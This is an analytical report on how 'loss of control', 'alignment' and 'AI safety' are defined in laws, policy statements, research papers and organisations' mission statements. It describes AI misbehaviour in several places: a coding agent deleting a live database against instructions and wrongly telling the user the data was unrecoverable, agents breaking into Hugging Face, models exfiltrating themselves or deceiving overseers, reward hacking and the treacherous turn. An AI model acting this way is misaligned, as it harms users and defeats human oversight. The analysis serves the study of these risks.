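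The code's definition is wider than Bostrom's in most ways. The model needn't be a superintelligence, and losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so a model that people can shut down but can't reliably direct would qualify. The possible causes include conflict with human values in general, not only with the makers' interests. The code is less strict in one respect, since it requires only that the risk be acceptable, while Bostrom wanted the makers to be sure in advance.

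The drafting history is also evidence against the common account. Early drafts listed violations of fundamental rights among the core risks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the third draft moved them to a second category of risks, which companies must address only if they find them in their own model. Loss of control stayed on the core list. If the term had been turning into a general name for responsible AI, the drafters could have put rights under it instead of separating the two.

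California's law followed in September. That June, a state working group had warned of growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The final law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

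The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not define "loss of control". It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as one way this might happen. The threshold for incident reports is much lower. A California State Assembly analysis lists loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" as a critical safety incident, so an injury to one person would be enough.

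California's wording therefore covers a wider range of AI systems than Bostrom's, but it applies only after someone has been hurt. That clause would require a report if a model escaped its developer's control and broke someone's arm, but not if it copied itself onto a thousand servers without injuring anyone, even though Bostrom would have found the second case far more alarming.

The law partly fills this gap. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, developers must also report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when no one is injured. But the clause doesn't cover behaviour in a test designed to bring it out, and it might not cover a model that escaped without deceiving its developer. The European code is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including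 one in which a model exfiltrates its own parameters.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan uses "control" in another sense. Under the heading of interpretability, control and robustness, it proposes a research programme led by the defence research agency DARPA with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). According to the plan, advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake because nobody can fully explain why a model produces a particular output. The proposal places no requirements on developers. It covers many more machines than Bostrom's definition, but it mainly addresses tools that are too unpredictable to use. Better control in this sense would let the armed forces use more AI, whereas Bostrom's control problem was a reason for caution.

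That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's full definition of loss of control, which covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, pursues different goals from theirs, goes beyond its intended scope, subverts shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

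Under a literal reading of the two senators' definition, a chatbot that replies in French after its operator told it to use English has caused a loss of control. The word "otherwise" might mean that everything on the list has to be harmful to humanity, and a sensible court would probably read it that way. Still, the definition is much looser than the careful one both senators heard from Russell in 2023.

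### "Human control" in politics

Politicians, campaigners and company leaders could be looser still, because nobody had to file a report on the basis of what they said.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is very close to Bostrom's problem, which also concerns superintelligence and requires a solution before it is built. But the statement also lists control among the things people might lose, next to freedom, civil liberties and dignity. There it means something like people's power over their own lives, which they could lose to a government or an employer as well as to a machine.

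Pope Leo XIV raised a different concern when he spoke to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also worried that giving AI systems legal personhood would obscure human responsibility. The danger here is that people let a machine decide and then don't answer for the result. This concern is closer to the European rules on human oversight and the campaign for meaningful human control of weapons than to Bostrom's.

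A few days later, *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026) criticised a post by Sam Altman, who had argued that people must never cede control to superintelligence. Altman also opposed any future in which people only do tasks that AI systems choose to reward.

A promise never to cede control, like the Lords committee's 2018 rule against giving AI autonomous power, doesn't cover a machine that takes control. Altman's wording applies better to passive loss of control, and O'Shei attacks it on that ground. He argues that AI already decides what gets rewarded, because programmers who refuse to use AI tools lose out to colleagues who use them. That isn't quite right, since an employer who sacks a programmer for refusing is a person making a decision. But if competitors leave the employer little choice, they are exerting the kind of pressure that Bengio and colleagues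 described in 2025. O'Shei also points out that Altman's company sells the tools.

The Trump and Xi talks in Shenzhen that November produced two versions of "human control". According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This covers all AI but is vague about what control means. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement about war. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that people "should always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI".

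"SI" stands for "superintelligence", which *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes as the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. "Control problem" mostly kept its narrow meaning, but "superintelligence" came to be used more broadly than Bostrom had used it. No army had a superintelligence by his definition when the two leaders made their agreement.

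Bessent's verb also changed as the news spread. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) stayed close to his words. Faisal's headline said people would stay "in control", and a week later Udinmwen's was *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Being involved differs from being in control, since Article 36's soldier, who fires whenever a computer tells him to, is involved in the decision but not meaningfully in control of it.

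Bessent's account is also unclear about which military decisions the agreement covers. Faisal quotes him as adding that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single lorry by itself would break a rule about "any" decision, but perhaps not one about major actions. Udinmwen reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The earlier agreement between Biden and Xi, made in November 2024 and concerning human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, was much easier to interpret.

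### One deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

Stix and colleagues use this kind of accident to compare the European code with the January 2025 report. They think the code's wording would cover it, because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, but the report's wording wouldn't, because he could easily regain control by stopping the agent at any time. He had trouble recovering his data, but that is different from losing control of the agent.

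Their reading of the European code is right if one considers only the definition. But under the code, companies should also consider severity when interpreting its list of risks, and a "systemic" risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Harm to one customer's database probably doesn't meet that standard, but a fault that made thousands of agents do the same thing on the same day might.

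| Definition or phrase | Does the deletion count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's control problem | No | The agent was no superintelligence, and people could correct it |
| Bletchley Declaration | Probably | The behaviour was unintended and against human intent |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Stopping the agent was cheap and easy |
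| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | It fits the definition, but the harm was too limited |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| US AI Action Plan | Can't say | The plan doesn't define loss of control |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, if taken literally | The agent disobeyed its instructions |
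| AI "always under human control" | Yes, if taken literally | For a moment, it wasn't |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No | The agent made no military decision |

The definitions that count the deletion are mostly the broadest ones, and none of them required Replit to do anything. A company could defend this by arguing that regulators would soon ignore the reports if they received one every time a chatbot failed to follow instructions. Stix and colleagues similarly worry about "crying wolf", and propose calling minor cases "deviation" and keeping "loss of control" for events that cause great damage or are hard to contain. They place the boundary at roughly $1.4 billion of economic harm, adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

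A threshold in dollars is easy to apply after an accident, but it is a poor measure of how close the accident came to being worse. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was much closer to what Bostrom feared than deleting a database is. Yet unless the break-in injured someone or did enormous damage, it would fall below Stix and colleagues' boundary and outside California's clause on loss of control. Under the European code, it would count as a cyberattack and, if the breach was serious, have to be reported within five days, whether or not anyone called it a loss of control.

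## What publications show about research priorities

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which restated several worries about powerful AI as problems in ordinary machine learning. The group included Christiano and the future head of Anthropic, Amodei. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They mentioned Bostrom's superintelligent agents with badly chosen objectives, but thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could lead to vague speculation.

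"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect), or close its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's phone because nobody has time to check all its decisions (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket as an experiment (unsafe exploration). Or it might ruin an office with a cleaning product that worked well in a factory, because conditions have changed since its training (distributional shift).

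"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a good place to look for evidence that new wording can change what people study. Two of the problems it describes, side effects and reward hacking, clearly have earlier versions in the older writing about superintelligence.

### The vase and the electrodes

The problem of side effects is the one Russell described in 2014, in which an objective leaves out variables that matter. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 0.1 for each second it takes. The direct route takes 5 seconds but breaks a vase, and the detour takes 9 seconds. The objective doesn't count the vase, so the robot takes the direct route, which scores 9.5 points compared with 9.1 for the detour.

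The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains too many other things the robot could break to list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing things. If the robot loses a point for every other object that ends up moved or broken, the direct route is worth only 8.5 and the robot takes the detour. But if somebody else moves a chair, the robot loses a point for that too, so it will put the chair back whenever this takes less than ten seconds. The designer can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But it isn't clear what doing "nothing" means for a robot that is already holding a heavy box.

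"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests penalising influence, so that a robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. This is close to what Bostrom called domesticity. One existing measure of influence is how many bits of information an agent's choices contribute to what happens next. That measure ignores the size of the effect, so a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as one bit, the same as the switch on a desk lamp.

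"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the form of the older argument, that a machine can do great harm through indifference, but mostly dropped the conflict between the machine and its makers. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine has a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off. In the paper's example, a robot knocks over a vase because its scoring doesn't count the damage. The vase is no threat to the robot, and the owner can buy another one and change the scoring. The paper mentions the problem of getting an agent to accept shutdown only in passing.

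Researchers then built tests for the smaller version of the problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to cross a simple simulated grid without leaving it in an irreversible state. The paper still defines AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, so the reason for the research had changed less than the experiments.

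Work on reward hacking kept more of Bostrom's original control problem. In his example, a machine whose goal is to please its sponsor puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Amodei and colleagues discussed agents that tamper with whatever computes their reward, and noted that if a person does the scoring, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". They proposed tripwires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone. They also conceded that a capable enough agent might recognize the trap, avoid it, and continue to misbehave in less obvious ways, which is what Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

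Bostrom thought that the makers of a superintelligence would get only one attempt at controlling it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly dropped that constraint. Amodei and colleagues expected developers of present systems to find most control faults in testing, or to fix them after losing a little advertising revenue. Focusing on present systems also let them use real cases, such as an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer.

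The paper did not extend its subject to everything in responsible AI. It listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that other people were working on. It also kept its distance from what it called the "Futurist Community", including Bostrom's institute and MIRI, whose work it thought had not focused much on modern machine learning. Like the later rewrite of Wikipedia's article, it brought in weaker machines without bringing in every kind of harm. (*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues gave "safety" a wider scope, which included monitoring and systemic effects.)

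### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to map AI safety and ethics research using 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 11,831, and screening by a language model left 6,442. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

The near tie between safety and ethics depends on which conferences were included. Two conferences on ethics, fairness and society supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the only specialist conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112.

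Their best-known figure is that 83.1% of collaborations are within AI safety or within AI ethics, rather than between the two. To see how the measure works, imagine a network of eight researchers. Four work on safety and have all written papers with one another, which makes six links. The other four work on ethics and form a ring in which each has written with two neighbours, which makes four more. One safety researcher has also written with two of the ethics researchers, which brings the total to twelve. The share of links that join people in the same field is called homophily, and here it is ten out of twelve, or 83%. If the links were random, it would be about 43% on average.

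In the real network, 73.5% of safety specialists' links went to other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics specialists' links went to other ethics specialists. In the invented network, the figures are 75% and 67%. Roytburg and Miller also randomly shuffled the labels many times, and the shuffled networks very rarely showed as much separation as the real one.

If a ninth researcher works on both subjects and has written with all the others, and her eight links count as outside either camp, homophily falls to 10 in 20, or 50%. The 83.1% figure seems to exclude such people, because the three published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if only links between specialists are counted. The same is true of the figures for the network without its best-connected authors. But people with keywords from both lists make up just over half of the authors in the network.

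Safety specialists and ethics specialists rarely write papers together, but this is not nearly enough to show that four-fifths of all the work is done in one field in isolation from the other.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two camps together. In the invented network, every route between the camps runs through the safety researcher with two ethics co-authors. If she leaves, the camps lose contact. In the real one, the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics specialists, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract makes a similar claim about 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors.)

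These figures are less striking when compared with those from the shuffled networks, where the top 1% lie on 52.9% of the routes and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which prolific authors connect everyone else, and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

Safety specialists were also more closely connected to one another than ethics specialists were. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety specialists, 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists and 16.9% of mixed pairs. An ethics specialist was thus slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a random safety specialist than to another ethics specialist, which the idea of two camps doesn't suggest. There is still a real gap between the groups, because random labels would have put 21.5% of mixed pairs within five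 links. At seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a camp was no longer statistically significant.

### What the word lists decide

The keywords used to separate safety papers from ethics papers include some of the terms whose history this report traces. "Loss of control", "AI control" and "capability control" are on the safety list, and "meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop" are on the ethics list. A paper about whether a soldier can call off a drone would probably count as ethics, and one about whether anyone can shut down the drone's software as safety. The published lists don't include "control problem".

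Other entries are very broad. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed because its authors validated their data.

This kind of study can show who works with whom, but not whether new terms changed the subject, because it identifies the subject by the terms papers use. It also starts in 2020, after most people working on Bostrom's problem had switched from "control" to "alignment".

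*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) relies on the histories of research fields rather than on keywords. It traces AI safety to fear of extinction, research on fair machine learning to fear of inequality, and research on robots that work with people to fear of physical accidents. Fairness research came partly out of data mining, and gained momentum from a journalistic investigation of software used in pretrial detention and from legal arguments about discrimination. Robotics research drew on human factors, Bainbridge's field. By this account, neither field branched off from the study of superintelligence, although the common account of a spreading term would suggest that both did.

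Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defined the scope of safety differently. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases, mostly of peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included the papers on machines that resist correction and on superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of the safety engineering already used for aircraft and power stations, and that it's a mistake to equate the field with extinction risk.

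Their method favours this conclusion to some extent. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on noisy data, although they did exclude papers that gave no clear safety motive. They acknowledge leaving out the forums where much of the writing on superintelligence appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, so a database of journals will miss much of their work. The smallest group also leaves out some work that Bostrom would recognise, because papers on goals that don't match human preferences went under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth-largest type.

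The two counts can classify the same paper differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found trust and accountability among the main concerns of safety research, whereas Roytburg and Miller include "algorithmic accountability" on their ethics list. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, all the ethics papers about such harm are also safety papers.

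In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a community forms around shared beliefs, rather than counting papers. They looked at the community's online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a student group, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Bostrom's ideas could plausibly have affected research in this way, by changing who went into it and what they cared about. But the study covers only this community, so it doesn't show whether fairness researchers recruit in much the same way. It also gives no reason to think that the student would have chosen differently if the forum had used the word "control" instead of "alignment".

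### Did superintelligence crowd out present harms?

People who study the current effects of AI often complain that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from those effects. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disagrees with, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were milder, saying that stories about superintelligence matter but may distract from pressing issues. One remarked that such scenarios are easy to talk about but aren't necessarily the greatest risk.

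The complaint that speculative dangers distract from present harms can be about the public's attention or about researchers' time and money. Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint about resources, which is that talent and funding go to speculative dangers while people already being harmed have to wait. Some critics add that this focus suits technology companies, because a future catastrophe is easier for them to discuss than a faulty product already on sale.

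In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives draw the public's attention away from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

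Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. In every group of the last and largest experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

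One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

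The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias and job losses, but they are much weaker evidence about research. They measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, using rating scales that let a person report more worry about everything at once without giving anything up. A laboratory that hires someone to study deception can't spend the same salary on someone to study discrimination, and editors and committee chairs also have limited space and time.

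The numbers of safety and ethics papers were roughly equal, so it is hard to argue that one had displaced the other in research by 2025. But these counts can't show how many ethics papers there would have been if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

Some present harms seem to get too little study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, out of 9,439 on generative AI, with particular attention to five dominant companies. They found significant gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright. They attribute these gaps to commercial incentives. As research moves into a few companies and closer to their product teams, outsiders learn less about what happens when people use the products. If that is right, a company would have much the same reason to avoid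 studying its addictive chatbot even if Bostrom had never written about superintelligence.

### Did a broad label dilute work on superintelligence?

The opposite complaint is that words like "safety" and "alignment" have become so broad that ordinary product development can pass for work on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano, who defined alignment narrowly, had worried about this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quantified the problem in *Safetywashing*.

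One study combined twelve tests of general ability into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. It used the Spearman correlation, which compares how two tests rank the same models. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap between neighbours, it is 90%.

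| Safety test | What a model has to do | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understand long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer (used to measure alignment) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
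| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

On every test, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety tests largely measured general ability. A company could therefore raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

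A property with a high correlation can still be important, since people are better off if a model repeats fewer myths, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures may well have changed.

These results don't support the idea that concern about bias caused the dilution. Scores on the main bias tests had low correlations with ability, so a company couldn't raise them much just by making a model more capable. The labels that had expanded to include ordinary progress were "alignment" and "scalable oversight", which came from people worried about advanced AI. By Christiano's definition, an AI that tries hard to help but gives a poor answer is still aligned, though it would lose points on MT-Bench.

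"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five problems. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues wrote that one approach to it would probably also be useful for purposes other than safety. By 2024, according to Ren and colleagues, people increasingly used the term for methods of improving a model's performance in mathematics.

They suggest three reasons for this: colleagues tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in whatever terms appeal to the people who award grants.

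This shows that the label had become less informative. Showing that work on superintelligence suffered would also require knowing how much of it there was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a field's 50 papers concern superintelligence in one year, and 60 of its 600 a few years later. The share falls from 40% to 10%, but the number of papers on the subject triples. If the broad label attracted the extra people and money, researchers working on superintelligence may have benefited from it. They lost out only if the newcomers took resources or attention that would otherwise have gone to them.

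### Deep learning as a rival explanation

Research on AI safety also changed because of advances in AI. From 2012, researchers had large neural networks that could recognise images and soon learned to play video games, which gave people who had been reasoning about hypothetical machines real systems to experiment on. Burden et al. describe the field as largely theoretical before 2014 and increasingly empirical afterwards. They credit both Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning with attracting researchers and funding. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had grown since 2016 and assumed that deep learning was part of the reason, but they didn't test this.

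Amodei and colleagues suggested a more specific reason why so few people had studied reward hacking and side effects earlier. An agent has to be fairly sophisticated before it can cheat its reward function in a dangerous way, and side effects are much more likely in complicated surroundings. By 2016 learning programs were already winning video games by exploiting glitches, so researchers could observe reward hacking without having any opinion about superintelligence.

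Fairness research, whose vocabulary owed little to Bostrom, grew in roughly the same years as safety research. It became a field with its own conference as organisations began to use machine learning to make decisions about people. This makes it more likely that the spread of machine learning also explains a large part of the growth in safety research.

Changes in vocabulary do not appear to have been the main cause of changes in what people researched. Christiano switched from the word "control" to "alignment" but kept working on much the same problem. Much of the work called "scalable oversight" also changed without a change of name.

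Wording may still have affected who joined the field. Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios partly because critics had found them too speculative, and some machine learning researchers who were happy to work on a clumsy cleaning robot might have ignored a paper about extinction. None of these studies can separate the effect of the wording from that of the deep learning boom, because the cleaning robot example appeared at about the same time as the boom. But almost nobody took up the phrase "value alignment" for more than a decade after Shapiro and Shachter used it in 2002.

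## What mission statements and grants show

A change of wording can affect research most directly when funders make it. Calls for proposals and the grants that follow are dated, so readers can check which changed first. Mission statements are also dated, but they are weaker evidence.

### From building a superintelligence to stopping one

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the statements of purpose from MIRI's annual tax forms. In 2000, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 this changed to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence and building a research community around it. In 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. From 2013 the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human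 intelligence "has a positive impact". Building such an intelligence was listed last among the ways to do this, with the qualification "as necessary".

According to MIRI, its founders originally wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. Most of the institute's research then moved to that problem, but it kept the word "Create" on its tax form until 2006.

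The institute did not announce its new name until 30 January 2013, although Burden et al. give the year as 2012. A few weeks before the announcement, Singularity University had taken over the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. That April the institute said it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI. Its name, stated mission and daily work all changed within a few months, but it was still working on how to give a superintelligence good goals.

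MIRI has since reversed the 2013 decision about outreach but kept its name. After the success of ChatGPT, it moved much of its effort into talking to politicians and the public. Its staff no longer expect anyone to solve alignment before companies build a superintelligence, and they want to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be wrong, and that the expected result is human extinction. In 2025 MIRI's researchers drafted an international agreement against building superintelligence too early and published a research agenda for an "Off Switch".

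MIRI still agrees with Bostrom that the control problem must be solved before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, but it has given up hope of solving it in time. It has therefore changed its proposed remedy much more than its view of the problem.

(MIRI's account of its own history also shows how new vocabulary gets into old events. It describes the institute's research in the early 2000s as work on "ASI alignment", while admitting that nobody would coin the term for another decade.)

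The British campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence too. In 2024 it was also campaigning to ban deepfakes, so its use of "control" has, if anything, narrowed. ControlAI now defines superintelligent AI as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and says on its website that nobody has a method to contain or control it. This defines superintelligence by power, whereas Bostrom defined it by intellect. A brilliant machine with no way to affect anything would meet Bostrom's definition but not ControlAI's.

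More than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign, including Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee proposed the AI code of 2018. The former defence secretary Lord Browne writes in his endorsement that "Control must come first", or people risk creating tools "that outpace our ability to govern them". He moves from control to governance within a sentence, but he is still writing about superintelligence, so he is using "control" loosely and not extending it to privacy or bias.

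### How long OpenAI's mission included "safely"

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission, and wrote that the word had been in every previous tax filing. The filings she reproduces don't bear this out. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, set out the same texts as a series of edits, which makes the changes easy to see. OpenAI added "safely" in the filing for 2022, kept it for 2023 and dropped it for 2024. (There were also only five changes, since Gioino lists six different wordings.)

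OpenAI referred to safety in every filing from 2016 to 2023. At first it aimed to help the world "build safe AI technology", and from 2021 it aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy" such technology itself. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped this language and gave its mission in a single sentence, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

"Safely" appeared even earlier, in OpenAI's December 2015 announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase also quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Here safety limits how widely people should share AI, so it concerns who gets the technology more than whether the technology obeys them.

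The sentence in the 2024 filing was also an old one, taken from the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) confirms the date. For more than six years, OpenAI's public mission statement differed from the one it gave the tax authorities. But in the Charter, OpenAI also promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

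OpenAI says the words had changed "to serve the same goal". That is a plausible account of what its leaders intended. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, objects that the boards of the company and its foundation will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. Willison points out that the tax authorities can use a charity's mission statement to judge whether it is sticking to its purpose. Ebrahim's objection therefore has some merit even if nobody at OpenAI changed their plans.

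OpenAI also deleted its promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is easier to explain. Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024, and that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company. A promise to ignore financial returns would have been awkward after that, but the restructuring didn't require removing the references to safety.

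Gioino says the foundation "ceded 74% control", because it now owns 26% of the company. Hawley used "control" in the same sense when he asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Gioino's description isn't quite accurate, since the foundation still appoints the company's board.

*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It drops the Charter's heading for long-term safety and its pledge to stop competing. Altman instead expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger them.

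The danger Altman puts first is that a few companies will end up "using and controlling superintelligence". That could happen only if somebody can control it. His concern is closer to Dai's worry about who would have control than to Bostrom's about whether the controls would work, and it resembles the founders' 2015 wish to distribute AI widely. OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission and the five principles in its public policy agenda that June.

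### The key phrases by year

Two other organisations had broad aims from the start. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. He used neither "alignment" nor "control" in its name, although he used both words elsewhere. A month later Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, whose full name ended "to Benefit People and Society". Its first programme covered safety alongside fairness, jobs, and cooperation between people and machines. This was responsible AI, though the founders didn't call it that, and they didn't need to broaden Bostrom's term to include these aims.

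| Year | Organisation | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Singularity Institute | "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI |
| 2010 | Singularity Institute | "humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| 2013 | MIRI | smarter-than-human intelligence with "a positive impact" |
| 2015 | OpenAI, announcement | AI distributed as widely "as is possible safely" |
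| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | "provably beneficial" systems |
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | AI "to Benefit People and Society" |
| 2018 | OpenAI, Charter | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" |
| 2021 | Anthropic, certificate of incorporation | "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" |
| 2021 | OpenAI, tax filing | "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | OpenAI, tax filing | AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
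| 2024 | OpenAI, tax filing | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" |
| 2026 | MIRI | "stop AI development altogether" until alignment is solved |
| 2026 | ControlAI | "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI" |

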